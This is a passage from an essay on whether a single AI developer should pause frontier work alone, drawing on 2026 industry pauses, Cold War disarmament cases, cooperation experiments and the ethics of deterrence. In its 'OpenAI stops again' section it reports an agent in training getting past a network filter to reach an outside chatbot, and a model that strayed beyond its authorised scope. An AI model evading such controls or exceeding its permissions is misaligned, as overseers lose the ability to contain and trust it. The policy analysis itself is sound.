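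OpenAI already had something to build on, because METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack in August. The promise also meant giving up much less than a pause would, and it has been harder to keep than to make. According to Zvi, both companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access that the promise implied, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Later in September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged similar steps across the industry, so if other companies now admit evaluators, it will be hard to tell how much Anthropic influenced them.

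Amodei argues from his own experience of hiring that rivals copy practices that attract recruits. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down what drew them to Anthropic, and claims that this works "almost without fail" once a few candidates have done so. He concedes that it works best for a company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi worries that some candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also points out that a company that races to set an example encourages others to race.

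Meta delayed its Muse model on its own. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns but implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

### OpenAI stops again

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It set no date for resuming, but said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) also links the pause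 to a series of security incidents.

A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had already trained the model, so it was withholding a release.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pause set OpenAI back. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still roughly matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI might have been well ahead without the pause, or it might have lost only a few weeks.

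Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, before OpenAI's announcement, so the release wasn't a reply to it. Google is the better test of whether others follow. On 30 September it announced Argon, the first of four Gemini models it has released in recent months. In an interview published by the *Financial Times* on 30 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said, "Being at the frontier is priority zero" (quoted in Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

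So Google did not match OpenAI's pause, and it gained ground during the autumn. This doesn't mean that it took over work OpenAI had given up, since it would probably have released its models at about the same time if OpenAI had never stopped. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* describes the launch as long awaited after Google had fallen behind. Kavukcuoglu credits the faster pace to AI that helps develop later models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*.

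### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before it trained these models, and that no accident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

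Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research experiments continue and will make up for some of the delay, but Anthropic will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January. Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

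Rivals can't easily verify Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. The article accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" on 26 October in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. A rival that suspects this has little reason to give up anything in return.

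According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In September OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but it had by then classed Astra's hacking abilities as critical under its own safety rules, which was reason enough to restrict them.

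OpenAI published its statement a few hours after Amodei's November essay. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and wanted each developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing a capability threshold. They did not announce a new pause, but OpenAI published figures it considers competitively sensitive, which show its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) over time. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify these figures, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that they are hard to compare between companies.

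OpenAI also complained that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and gave its September pause as an example. It wants labs to coordinate on shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, but it did not offer to follow Anthropic in stopping.

Anthropic may even have been following OpenAI. It said in its October prospectus that it had "recently" chosen to delay, and OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models about a month before. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, mentions that OpenAI had to slow down by about as much this autumn, so a delay would have set Anthropic back less. If Anthropic would have trained on schedule had OpenAI not stopped, it was following OpenAI. Amodei gives the higher standard as the reason for the delay, and no public evidence establishes whether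 OpenAI's decision also influenced it.

The two companies have made four pauses since July, counting the August restrictions, and neither has given the other's pause as its reason. This is only weak evidence against matching. If each pause had an independent 20 per cent chance of being matched, the break-even figure from the earlier example, all four would still go unmatched 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). The companies also did little to attract followers. They stopped to fix their own problems, gave outsiders little means of checking, and did not offer to stop for longer if others joined them.

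### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out how one superpower might invite the other to follow it in disarming. He started from the problem that each saw the other's concessions as tricks. They could not begin to disarm without trust, and they had no way to earn it.

Osgood proposed a method he called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), in which one side announces a series of small concessions in advance and carries out each on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything. Each step should be easy to verify and come with an invitation to respond in kind. The first mover should persist for some time without a response, because suspicion fades slowly. It takes larger steps if the other side reciprocates and resists firmly if the other side tries to exploit the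 concessions. Throughout, it keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, so that no single step endangers it.

GRIT suits an assurance game, in which each side would stop if it trusted the other to do the same. If the rival instead has prisoner's dilemma preferences, the steps won't persuade it to stop, but the first mover learns this without giving up much. For an AI developer, a first step might be to halt large training runs for two weeks, have outside evaluators confirm the halt, and offer to extend it to a month if a rival joins.

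### Four attempts by the superpowers

The Cold War provides several cases in which one government went first.

| First step | The other side's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, June 1963: no nuclear tests in the atmosphere while others refrain | The Soviet Union refrained too | The two countries and Britain signed a partial test ban in August 1963 |
| Nixon, November 1969: the United States gives up biological weapons | The Soviet Union signed a ban in 1972 | It secretly expanded its own programme |
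| Gorbachev, August 1985: the Soviet Union stops all nuclear tests | The United States kept testing | The Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 |
| Bush, September 1991: the United States withdraws most short-range nuclear weapons | Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later | Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons, without inspections |

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated the events of 1963 as a test of ideas like Osgood's. Kennedy announced on 10 June that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Soviet newspapers printed the speech, the Soviet Union stopped jamming Western broadcasts, and Khrushchev said it would stop producing strategic bombers. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow.

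Kennedy gave up little by taking this step. The United States had finished its latest series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn, and the Soviet Union had not tested since December. The two governments had been discussing a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them both, much as the Hugging Face attack alarmed more than one AI company. Kennedy probably helped them reach an agreement they already wanted. It did not cover underground tests, which both countries still valued and continued until the early 1990s. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

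Nixon's renunciation was unconditional. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 with no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, then created Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian front that helped hide a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Russian government admitted the programme only in 1992.

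In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Ken Alibek, a former senior official at Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had really stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has argued that American intelligence may have encouraged their doubts by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret programme. So a real pause may fail to reassure a rival that can't verify it, and the rival may sign an agreement and then break it. Yet Nixon's decision was not obviously a mistake. His advisers thought biological weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear ones, so the United States lost little by giving them up, even against a rival that cheated.

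Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests is the closest of these cases to a limited pause that a rival is unwilling to join. It began on 6 August 1985 and was to last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States also stopped. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable, that it could not adequately verify a ban, and that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of its own tests. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. American instruments could detect that the large Soviet tests had stopped, but Reagan's government wanted to go on testing whatever the Soviet Union did.

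The moratorium did have some effect. In 1986 American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes how scientists on both sides worked for such changes. Gorbachev announced another halt in October 1991, and Congress imposed one on American testing within a year. By then, however, the Soviet Union had dissolved and the case for new warheads was much weaker.

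The initiatives of 1991 produced the fastest response. Susan Koch's history, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012), describes how a small group prepared the American cuts within weeks. Bush announced them on 27 September without waiting for Soviet agreement, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar cuts and some additional ones. He was probably responding to Bush's move, since he would hardly have announced such similar cuts so soon if Bush had done nothing. But a failed coup in Moscow that August had made both governments worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up, and the end of the Cold War in Europe had left many of the American weapons without a purpose. American officials later doubted that Russia had carried out all of its promises.

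In both 1963 and 1991, a recent shock had given the two sides similar aims, and the first step required little sacrifice. The AI companies had such a shock in July 2026, but their rivals earn money from the work that a pause would stop. Each government also had one main rival to persuade and could watch it by satellite, whereas an AI developer has several rivals, and satellite photographs of a data centre do not show what is running inside. The four cases are famous rather than representative, so the two good responses among them do not show that a rival has a 50 per cent chance of matching the first actor's step.

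### Cooperation in the laboratory

In an experiment, unlike in history, researchers can vary what other people do and hold everything else fixed. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr did this in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), where 44 students in Zurich played a public-goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens and chose how many to keep and how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so a contributor lost 0.6 on each token while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

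The game was a prisoner's dilemma with four players. If all four students contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens. If nobody contributed, each kept 20. If one student contributed everything and the others nothing, that student ended up with 8 and the others with 28 each.

Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. Each then filled in a schedule listing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The experimenters picked one member of each group at random and used the schedule to set that member's contribution, based on the first choices of the other three. Any line of a schedule could therefore have cost the student money. The students played only once, so they could not gain from a reputation for cooperating.

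| How students responded to the others' average | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Gave more when the others gave more | 50% |
| Gave nothing, whatever the others gave | About 30% |
| Gave more up to a point, then less | About 14% |
| Showed no clear pattern | The rest |

Half the students were therefore conditional cooperators, though most of these gave somewhat less than the others' average. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) tested 140 people in a similar way and had them play the game repeatedly. Contributions fell over time, which they attributed mainly to people who cooperated but gave slightly less than they expected others to give. The proportion of conditional cooperators also varies between populations. In *Conditional Cooperation on Three Continents* (2008), Martin Kocher and colleagues put it at about 81 per cent among their American participants, but only 44 per cent among the Austrians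 and 42 per cent among the Japanese.

The students responded to the average of what everyone else did, so their behaviour doesn't show that half of all AI companies would follow a lone pause. If one of five developers stops, each of the others sees one rival pausing and three continuing, and a conditional cooperator that matched the average would cut its work by only a quarter. A pause that needs all four rivals also fails if even one of them is a free rider. If each rival independently has a 30 per cent chance of being a free rider, the probability that all four would cooperate is at most 24 per cent.

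In other experiments, one member of the group contributes first while the rest watch. Werner Güth and colleagues, in *Leading by Example with and without Exclusion Power in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (2007), found that this raised the group's contributions, and raised them much more when the leader could also exclude members. A developer can't exclude its rivals from the AI industry, though a government could come close by refusing them licences or chips.

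In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (2003), Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden studied a situation more like a dangerous race, in which participants could make money by investing in something that harmed everyone in the group. When a leader went first and set a good example, the followers invested about 13 per cent less in the harmful option than they did without a leader. If rival developers responded similarly, they would slow down slightly, but none would stop.

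The reason followers respond matters for AI. Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund (2007) ran a two-player game in which the return on contributing could be zero, moderate or high. When only the first player knew the return, having that player go first increased total contributions, because the second player took the first's contribution as evidence that contributing was worthwhile. When both players knew the return, having one go first made no difference to the total. In that game, leaders succeeded by revealing information rather than by making followers want to reciprocate.

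A developer's pause might lead rivals to stop too if the company had seen something alarming in its own models that they had not. A costly pause would make its warning more believable. Rivals learn little from the pause, however, if the developer has already published what it found or if they have had similar accidents. A pause of a few weeks at a convenient moment is also only weak evidence that the company has seen anything frightening.

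In most of these games, the players also start with the same resources and know it. M. Vittoria Levati, Matthias Sutter and Eline van der Heijden (2007) gave some players more money than others. A leader still increased contributions, but by less than when everyone had the same amount, and had almost no effect when the players didn't know how the money was distributed. Frontier developers differ greatly in computing power and keep much of what they have secret.

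The participants in these games were mostly students playing for small sums, who could see exactly what others had contributed and could not go bankrupt. Companies must answer to investors, and a 2003 review by Tim Wildschut and colleagues found that groups tend to compete harder than individuals in laboratory dilemmas. Free riding also does less harm in the games than in the AI race. If one student in a group of four keeps all her tokens, the other three still get back more than they put in, but a single AI developer that keeps going may build the system that the others gave up money to delay.

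## When does a lone pause resemble taking part in collective restraint?

Some people see a lone pause as one company's share of a restraint that every developer owes. On this view, the company is like someone who gives up flying before her neighbours do, which cuts emissions even if none of them ever joins her. If they're right, it matters less that rivals have seldom followed, because the pause does its share of the good anyway. But this depends on whether restraint by several AI developers adds up in the way that cuts in emissions do.

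### How contributions add up

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two alternatives to economists' earlier assumption that the amount of a shared good was the total of everyone's contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets. Hirshleifer's example is a low-lying island where each landowner maintains a stretch of dike, so the sea comes in wherever the dike is lowest. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

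Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each do a third of the work towards a dangerous system that is two years away, and none of them can work any faster. Under this sum rule, if A stops, progress slows by a third and the system is three years away.

Now suppose developers A, B and C each have a model that could help someone design a pandemic virus, and a terrorist group will steal whichever model is easiest to take. A and B guard their models well, but C doesn't. If A deletes its model, the terrorists will steal C's, as they would have done anyway. Under this weakest-link rule, only C can reduce the danger.

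For the best-shot rule, suppose each developer is looking for a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems and will publish whatever it finds. One success is enough for all three. If A pauses and moves its staff to this research, A may help everyone even if B and C change nothing.

Hirshleifer showed that people tend to contribute too little under all three rules, with the mildest shortfall under the weakest-link rule and the worst under the best-shot rule. A landowner whose neighbours have all built their dikes two metres high has a good reason to do the same, because her own land and the rest of the island depend on it. Under the best-shot rule, one large contribution is enough, so everyone hopes somebody else will make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play games under each rule and found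 the pattern the theory predicted.

A joint pause may be easiest to keep under the weakest-link rule, even though that rule makes a lone pause most futile. A developer that knows the others have stopped also knows that it would undo the whole effort by continuing. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. But the developers first have to trust each other to stop. John Van Huyck and colleagues (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 people play a weakest-link game repeatedly, and within ten rounds most players were choosing the lowest possible effort. Most pairs who kept the same partner learned to choose the highest. This is mildly encouraging, because the number of frontier developers is much closer to two than to sixteen.

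### Which rule fits an AI catastrophe?

If several developers each add some risk of catastrophe, but none is certain to cause one, a pause by one of them can lower the total risk. AI is therefore not a clear case of the weakest-link rule, even though a single careless developer might be enough to kill everyone. The table gives invented risks for three developers and assumes that when one stops, the others carry on as before.

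| Each developer's risk of causing a catastrophe | Total risk if all continue | If A stops | If C stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% each, independent | 27% | 19% | 19% |
| A 5%, B 5%, C 30%, independent | 37% | 34% | 10% |
| 10% each, from a flaw that all three share | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the first row, the chance that all three systems turn out safe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. If A stops, it rises to 81 per cent, so A removes roughly its share of the risk, as it would under the sum rule. In the second row, C's behaviour matters far more than A's, but A's pause still lowers the risk by about three percentage points. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls such intermediate cases "weaker link" and treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule as the extreme. A's pause achieves nothing only in the last row, where either all three systems are dangerous or none is, so the risk stays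 the same if even one developer continues.

AI companies train their models in similar ways, and Christiano traces the danger to methods they have in common. So their risks are probably far from independent, and the actual case falls somewhere between the first row and the last. A lone pause by a typical developer would then do some good, but less than its share, even before counting any work that rivals take over.

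A dangerous system arrives when the first developer builds it, so delaying it is usually a weakest-link problem in which everyone has to slow down. The exception is when the leader pauses and its rivals progress partly by copying it. Suppose A is 12 months from a dangerous system, B and C are 15 months away, and B and C owe 30 per cent of their speed to copying A. If A stops, B takes three months to reach A's present level. It then has nobody to copy, so the remaining distance takes about 17 months instead of 12. The dangerous system arrives after about 20 months, a delay of about eight months. If B stops instead, there is no delay, because A still gets there in 12 months.

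A clear leader that pauses can therefore do more than its share. But no company has much of a lead now. Zvi reported in November that, on one capability index, Google's Gemini 4 Neon was one point behind OpenAI's best model and four behind Anthropic's.

### Emissions, fish and warheads

Whether a lone pause resembles taking part in collective restraint also depends on how rivals use the opportunity it gives them and what happens to the developer that paused. The table compares a pause with three more familiar kinds of restraint.

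| Condition | Cutting emissions | Limiting a catch | Giving up nuclear weapons | Pausing frontier AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial restraint brings partial benefit | Yes, almost in proportion | Yes, unless the stock is near collapse | Yes, if a one-sided war kills fewer people | Some, depending on how far developers' risks are independent |
| Rivals do not absorb what one party gives up | Largely true | False if other boats have room | True | Roughly true for weeks, doubtful for years |
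| Others can see and check it | Yes | Easily in port, less so at sea | Largely, with satellites and inspectors | Poorly, without evaluators inside the company |
| The party can reverse it | Yes | Yes, by the next season | Only over years | Yes, but it may not regain its lead |
| Those who continue gain no lasting control | True | True | Doubtful | Unknown |

Climate change comes closest to the sum rule. Warming is almost proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so cutting a tonne does as much good in one country as in any other. But a cut in one country can raise emissions elsewhere, which is called leakage. If a country taxes carbon, some of its steelmaking may move abroad, and because the country buys less oil, the world price falls and others burn more. Christoph Böhringer and colleagues compared a group of economic models in 2012 and reported leakage estimates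 of 5 to 19 per cent, with an average of 12. So a country that cuts 100 tonnes usually lowers global emissions by more than 80, and leakage doesn't make its effort futile.

Lone restraint is much less reliable in fishing, because other boats can catch what one leaves behind. Suppose a stock of 100 tonnes will recover if at least 40 are left at the end of the season, and three boats, A, B and C, each catch 25, leaving only 25. If A stays in port and the others catch the same amount as before, 50 tonnes remain and the stock recovers. But if B and C have room in their holds, they may catch 37 tonnes each, which leaves 26. A has then given up a season's income to save one tonne of fish, and the stock still collapses.

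A company that pauses faces a similar problem, because developers compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez argues that rivals can win over more of each every week that a company pauses. However, a rival can't turn new customers into progress as quickly as a boat can fill its hold. The rival first has to raise money, buy chips and find somewhere to run them, which can take a year or more. Rivals could probably take over little of the work a developer gave up during a three-month pause, but might take over most of it during a three-year one. The shorter the pause, then, the more it resembles a cut in emissions rather than a boat staying in port.

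Fishing communities have sometimes sustained collective restraint by making it easy to see. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom describes the inshore fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who draw lots each September for fishing spots and then move one spot along each day. Anyone who cheats has to fish in someone else's spot, where the rightful fisher will notice. A lone pause can do good even if nobody sees it, as an unnoticed cut in emissions does. But others can't join a pause they don't know about or don't believe in, so an invisible pause is a poor way to begin a collective one. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested that developers could use the perplexity of their models as a shared measure of progress. A number that each company calculates for itself would be much weaker evidence than Alanya's fishers have, unless evaluators inside the company could check it.

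A company that takes the kind of limited pause Irving defends keeps its researchers and chips, so it can restart within days, whereas a country that has dismantled its warheads and closed its factories would need years to rebuild them. Still, the company can't recover the lost time, just as a fisher can't recover a missed season. Unlike a missed fishing season, a few lost months in AI could have permanent consequences if a rival used them to build something nobody could catch up with.

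The most serious difference between a lone pause and a lone cut in emissions is that a competitor who keeps building AI might gain power over the developer that paused. A country that keeps burning coal may sell cheaper steel than one that has stopped, but it can't use the coal to rule the other country. A nuclear-armed state, by contrast, might be able to coerce one that has disarmed. If the first company to build superintelligence could disable its competitors' systems or take over a government, a developer that had paused might never get another chance to influence events.

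If winning brings lasting control, everyone outside the winning company has reason to fear it, whichever company wins, so the prospect of such control isn't straightforwardly a reason to race. A developer that cites the danger of a rival's control must explain why its own would be better, and who outside the company could take it away. Unlike nuclear powers, companies in the same country also have a government above them that could stop one from exploiting another's restraint.

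### Unilateral nuclear disarmament

Philosophers argued about going first most intensely in the 1980s, when many people in the West wanted their governments to give up nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. In 1982 Douglas Lackey argued for American disarmament purely from its likely outcomes, an argument he restated in *Immoral Risks* (1985). A war between two nuclear-armed sides would probably be two-sided, while a disarmed United States might suffer a one-sided attack. Lackey estimated that a two-sided war would kill at least 15 times as many people. So deterrence saves lives on balance only if an attack on a disarmed United States would be more than 15 times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence. If the chance of such an attack were 15 per cent, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 1 per cent, which Lackey did not believe it could do.

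Counting only deaths leaves out the chance that the Soviet Union would blackmail a disarmed country without attacking it. Lackey discusses blackmail in his other work but treats lives as the main thing at stake. McMahan (1986) sets out an argument for disarmament with a more general premise. The premise is that one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad outcome somewhat more likely, as long as the increase isn't much larger than the decrease and there are no other serious drawbacks.

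Lackey's ratio does not apply to AI. When one side disarms, a war would be less deadly because half the missiles are gone. If one developer stops and its rival then loses control of a superintelligent system, the result is as deadly as if both had been building one. The ratio of 15 to one becomes roughly one to one, so the comparison depends on whether the pause makes the catastrophe less likely. McMahan's premise does apply, but a developer can use it only if pausing reduces the risk of extinction while raising another risk, such as a rival dominating the industry. If the rival is much more reckless, pausing could make both extinction and the rival's dominance more likely.

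Lackey's 1985 paper adds a fairness argument that suits AI better. He notes that the five countries then practising deterrence had only a third of the world's population, but that a nuclear winter would kill people everywhere. He draws on the legal scholar George Fletcher, who held that imposing a risk is fair if it is reciprocal, as when drivers endanger each other. Countries without nuclear weapons can't reciprocate, and the nuclear powers try hard to keep it that way. Most people likewise live in countries with no frontier AI developer, and they bear the risk without comparable power over the companies that create it. Their complaint against a developer doesn't depend on what its rivals do, though by pausing alone, a developer would answer only the complaint about its own conduct.

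Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), defends deterrence even on the assumption that retaliation would be wrong. He imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity, so the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argues that this case is an exception to the widely accepted principle that it's wrong to intend to do what you know to be wrong, because the intention will very probably prevent the attack and so will probably never be carried out. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), agreed that forming the intention would be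 right in such a case.

Kavka's argument depends on the premise that, when an enormous harm is at stake and people would suffer grave injustice, we should do whatever has the best expected outcome, as long as this involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Even if a developer accepts this premise, Kavka's defence of a threat can't justify staying in the race. A deterrent succeeds when nobody uses it, but a developer stays in the race only by training more powerful systems. These can escape or fall into the wrong hands even if the developer never releases them, so the danger comes from carrying out the policy as intended.

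The paradox does apply to a company that pauses and says it will resume unless others join, if its leaders believe that resuming would be wrong. Kavka's argument suggests that they might still be right to intend to resume, because the prospect could persuade a rival to stop. But he also argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form such an intention, because the agent would know that there would be conclusive reasons not to act on it when the time came. The more scrupulous the company's leaders were, the less believable their threat would then be. If resuming would be permissible, they can sincerely intend to do it and there is no paradox.

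John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez rejected this way of reasoning in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They held that nobody may ever intend to kill innocent people, even conditionally and even to prevent something worse. They thought Western deterrence involved such an intention because it threatened Soviet cities, and that a democracy could not be bluffing when thousands of officers had to stand ready to carry out the threat. They concluded that the West must disarm at once, alone if necessary, although they recognised that Soviet domination might well follow. They also denied that anyone could weigh the outcomes against each other, because they thought lives, liberty and justice have no common measure, an objection that applies to Lackey's calculations as much as to his opponents'.

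Anthony Kenny takes a similar position in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985). He accepts that some uses of nuclear weapons, such as depth charges against submarines, could be legitimate, but not full-scale nuclear war. As Gerald Dworkin explains in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Kenny is among those who argue that deterrence is impermissible because the use it threatens is impermissible.

An absolute rule of this kind would require a developer to stop regardless of what its rivals did. But the rule that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez defend forbids *intending* to kill innocent people, and AI developers at worst knowingly risk killing them. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez did not think accepting deaths as a side effect was always wrong, and judged such cases partly by whether the risk was fair to the people who bore it. An absolute ban on dangerous training runs therefore needs another premise, that some risks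 are too grave to impose for any reason. That premise may be true, but the case against nuclear deterrence doesn't establish it.

### Alexander's analogies and Pace's

In a reply to Vitalik that Pace quotes, Alexander compares a lone pause to four things he thinks nobody should demand. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a campaign. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but doesn't think any country should give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs. He considers Twitter terrible but stays on it because he thinks bad people would dominate the public square if good people left. Alexander concedes that none of these analogies is perfect.

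In Pace's first case, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks what the government should do about the second militia once the government has disrupted the cartels. Most people would say it should arrest the militia too. This case differs from Ukraine's in whether the careful party is defending something it already has or trying to seize power that nobody has yet. Ukraine's army protects an existing state from an invader, whereas a company racing to build superintelligence is trying to obtain a power that would threaten everyone, including people who have never threatened the company.

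The nuclear cases differ in whether a second arsenal deters use of the first or adds another way for everyone to die. In Alexander's case, a country keeps its existing weapons to deter attack. In Pace's, firing more than 100 warheads would cause human extinction. Badistan is secretly building enough to threaten this and take power, and Thirdistan is racing to do the same first, supposedly to stop Badistan. A frontier developer is more like Thirdistan in that it is building something new, and its new model doesn't deter rivals from building theirs. As the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven points out, a nuclear warhead that works as designed devastates its target, but a superintelligent system could work as designed and still escape its makers' control. Building one first therefore wouldn't ensure that a company could control it.

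Pace imagines TwitBook, a social media platform so addictive that its users are dying, and FaceSpace, an equally deadly rival whose founders promise to fix it once everyone has joined. The dispute is over whether taking part is itself harmful. One more sensible person on Twitter probably makes it slightly better, but anyone who builds FaceSpace exposes more people to a deadly platform in return for a promise that the founders may not be able to keep. Alexander's example fits someone who uses AI or argues about it in public much better than someone who trains a frontier model.

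Pace's last case is a safety company that decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's and "slightly smarter about safety". The natural comparison is with Alexander's vote for the Democrats. An election has a fixed date and somebody will win it, so voting for the better party doesn't bring bad government any closer. If the doomsday device would also be finished on a fixed date whoever took part, it would make sense to back the more careful builder. The comparison fails if another builder brings that date forward or adds its own chance of an accident. It also matters how much better the lesser evil is, and Pace helps his own argument by making the company only "slightly" smarter about safety.

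Pace's Mexican and nuclear cases are also easier than the situation Alexander asks about, because Pace supposes that the government, or Goodistan, has already disrupted the worse party's plan. Alexander asks what the better party should do while the worse one is still racing and nobody can stop it. If the cartels were about to take the capital and the army had fled, many people would want the second militia to fight, even if they dreaded what it might do afterwards.

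Alexander's cases have the opposite fault, because the better side in them could not destroy everyone by accident. Suppose that Ukraine's only effective defence were an untested weapon with a one in ten chance of killing everybody on Earth, and that Russia were developing the same weapon. Few people would then think it absurd to ask Ukraine not to build it. People would want to know how likely Russia was to finish its own, whether Ukraine's weapon would help prevent that, and whether anyone had tried to get both countries to stop.

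## If all developers ought to pause together, must one pause when the others do not?

Suppose a coordinated pause would be better than anything else the developers could do. It doesn't follow that each developer ought to pause, even though a joint pause consists of individual pauses. The same inference fails in simpler cases. Suppose two passers-by find a man trapped under a steel beam, and they ought to lift it off him together. Whether one of them should lift her end depends on whether the other helps, because if she lifts alone, the beam will roll onto the man's chest.

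If a developer's rivals won't pause, it therefore takes a further principle to derive that developer's own duty from the joint one. Philosophers have proposed several.

### Two buttons

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, reduces the problem to two people, Whiff and Poof. Each can push a button or leave it alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. Each number is the value of an outcome for the world as a whole.

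| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

As in the assurance game, each person does best by doing what the other does, so if neither pushes, each has done the best he could given the other's choice. Neither has acted wrongly under act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own consequences. Yet together they got 6, when they could have had 10 if both had pushed. Regan calls the theory indeterminate because people who follow it perfectly may end up with either result.

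Two developers could both continue, and each could truthfully say that pausing alone would have made things worse. This could happen even if both were entirely unselfish and wanted the same outcome for the world.

Some utilitarians think this is too pessimistic. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that two rational, well-meaning people who know this about each other will choose the best combination. Regan agrees that they obviously should, but denies that act utilitarianism requires it. If Poof fails to push, for whatever reason, the theory requires Whiff not to push either.

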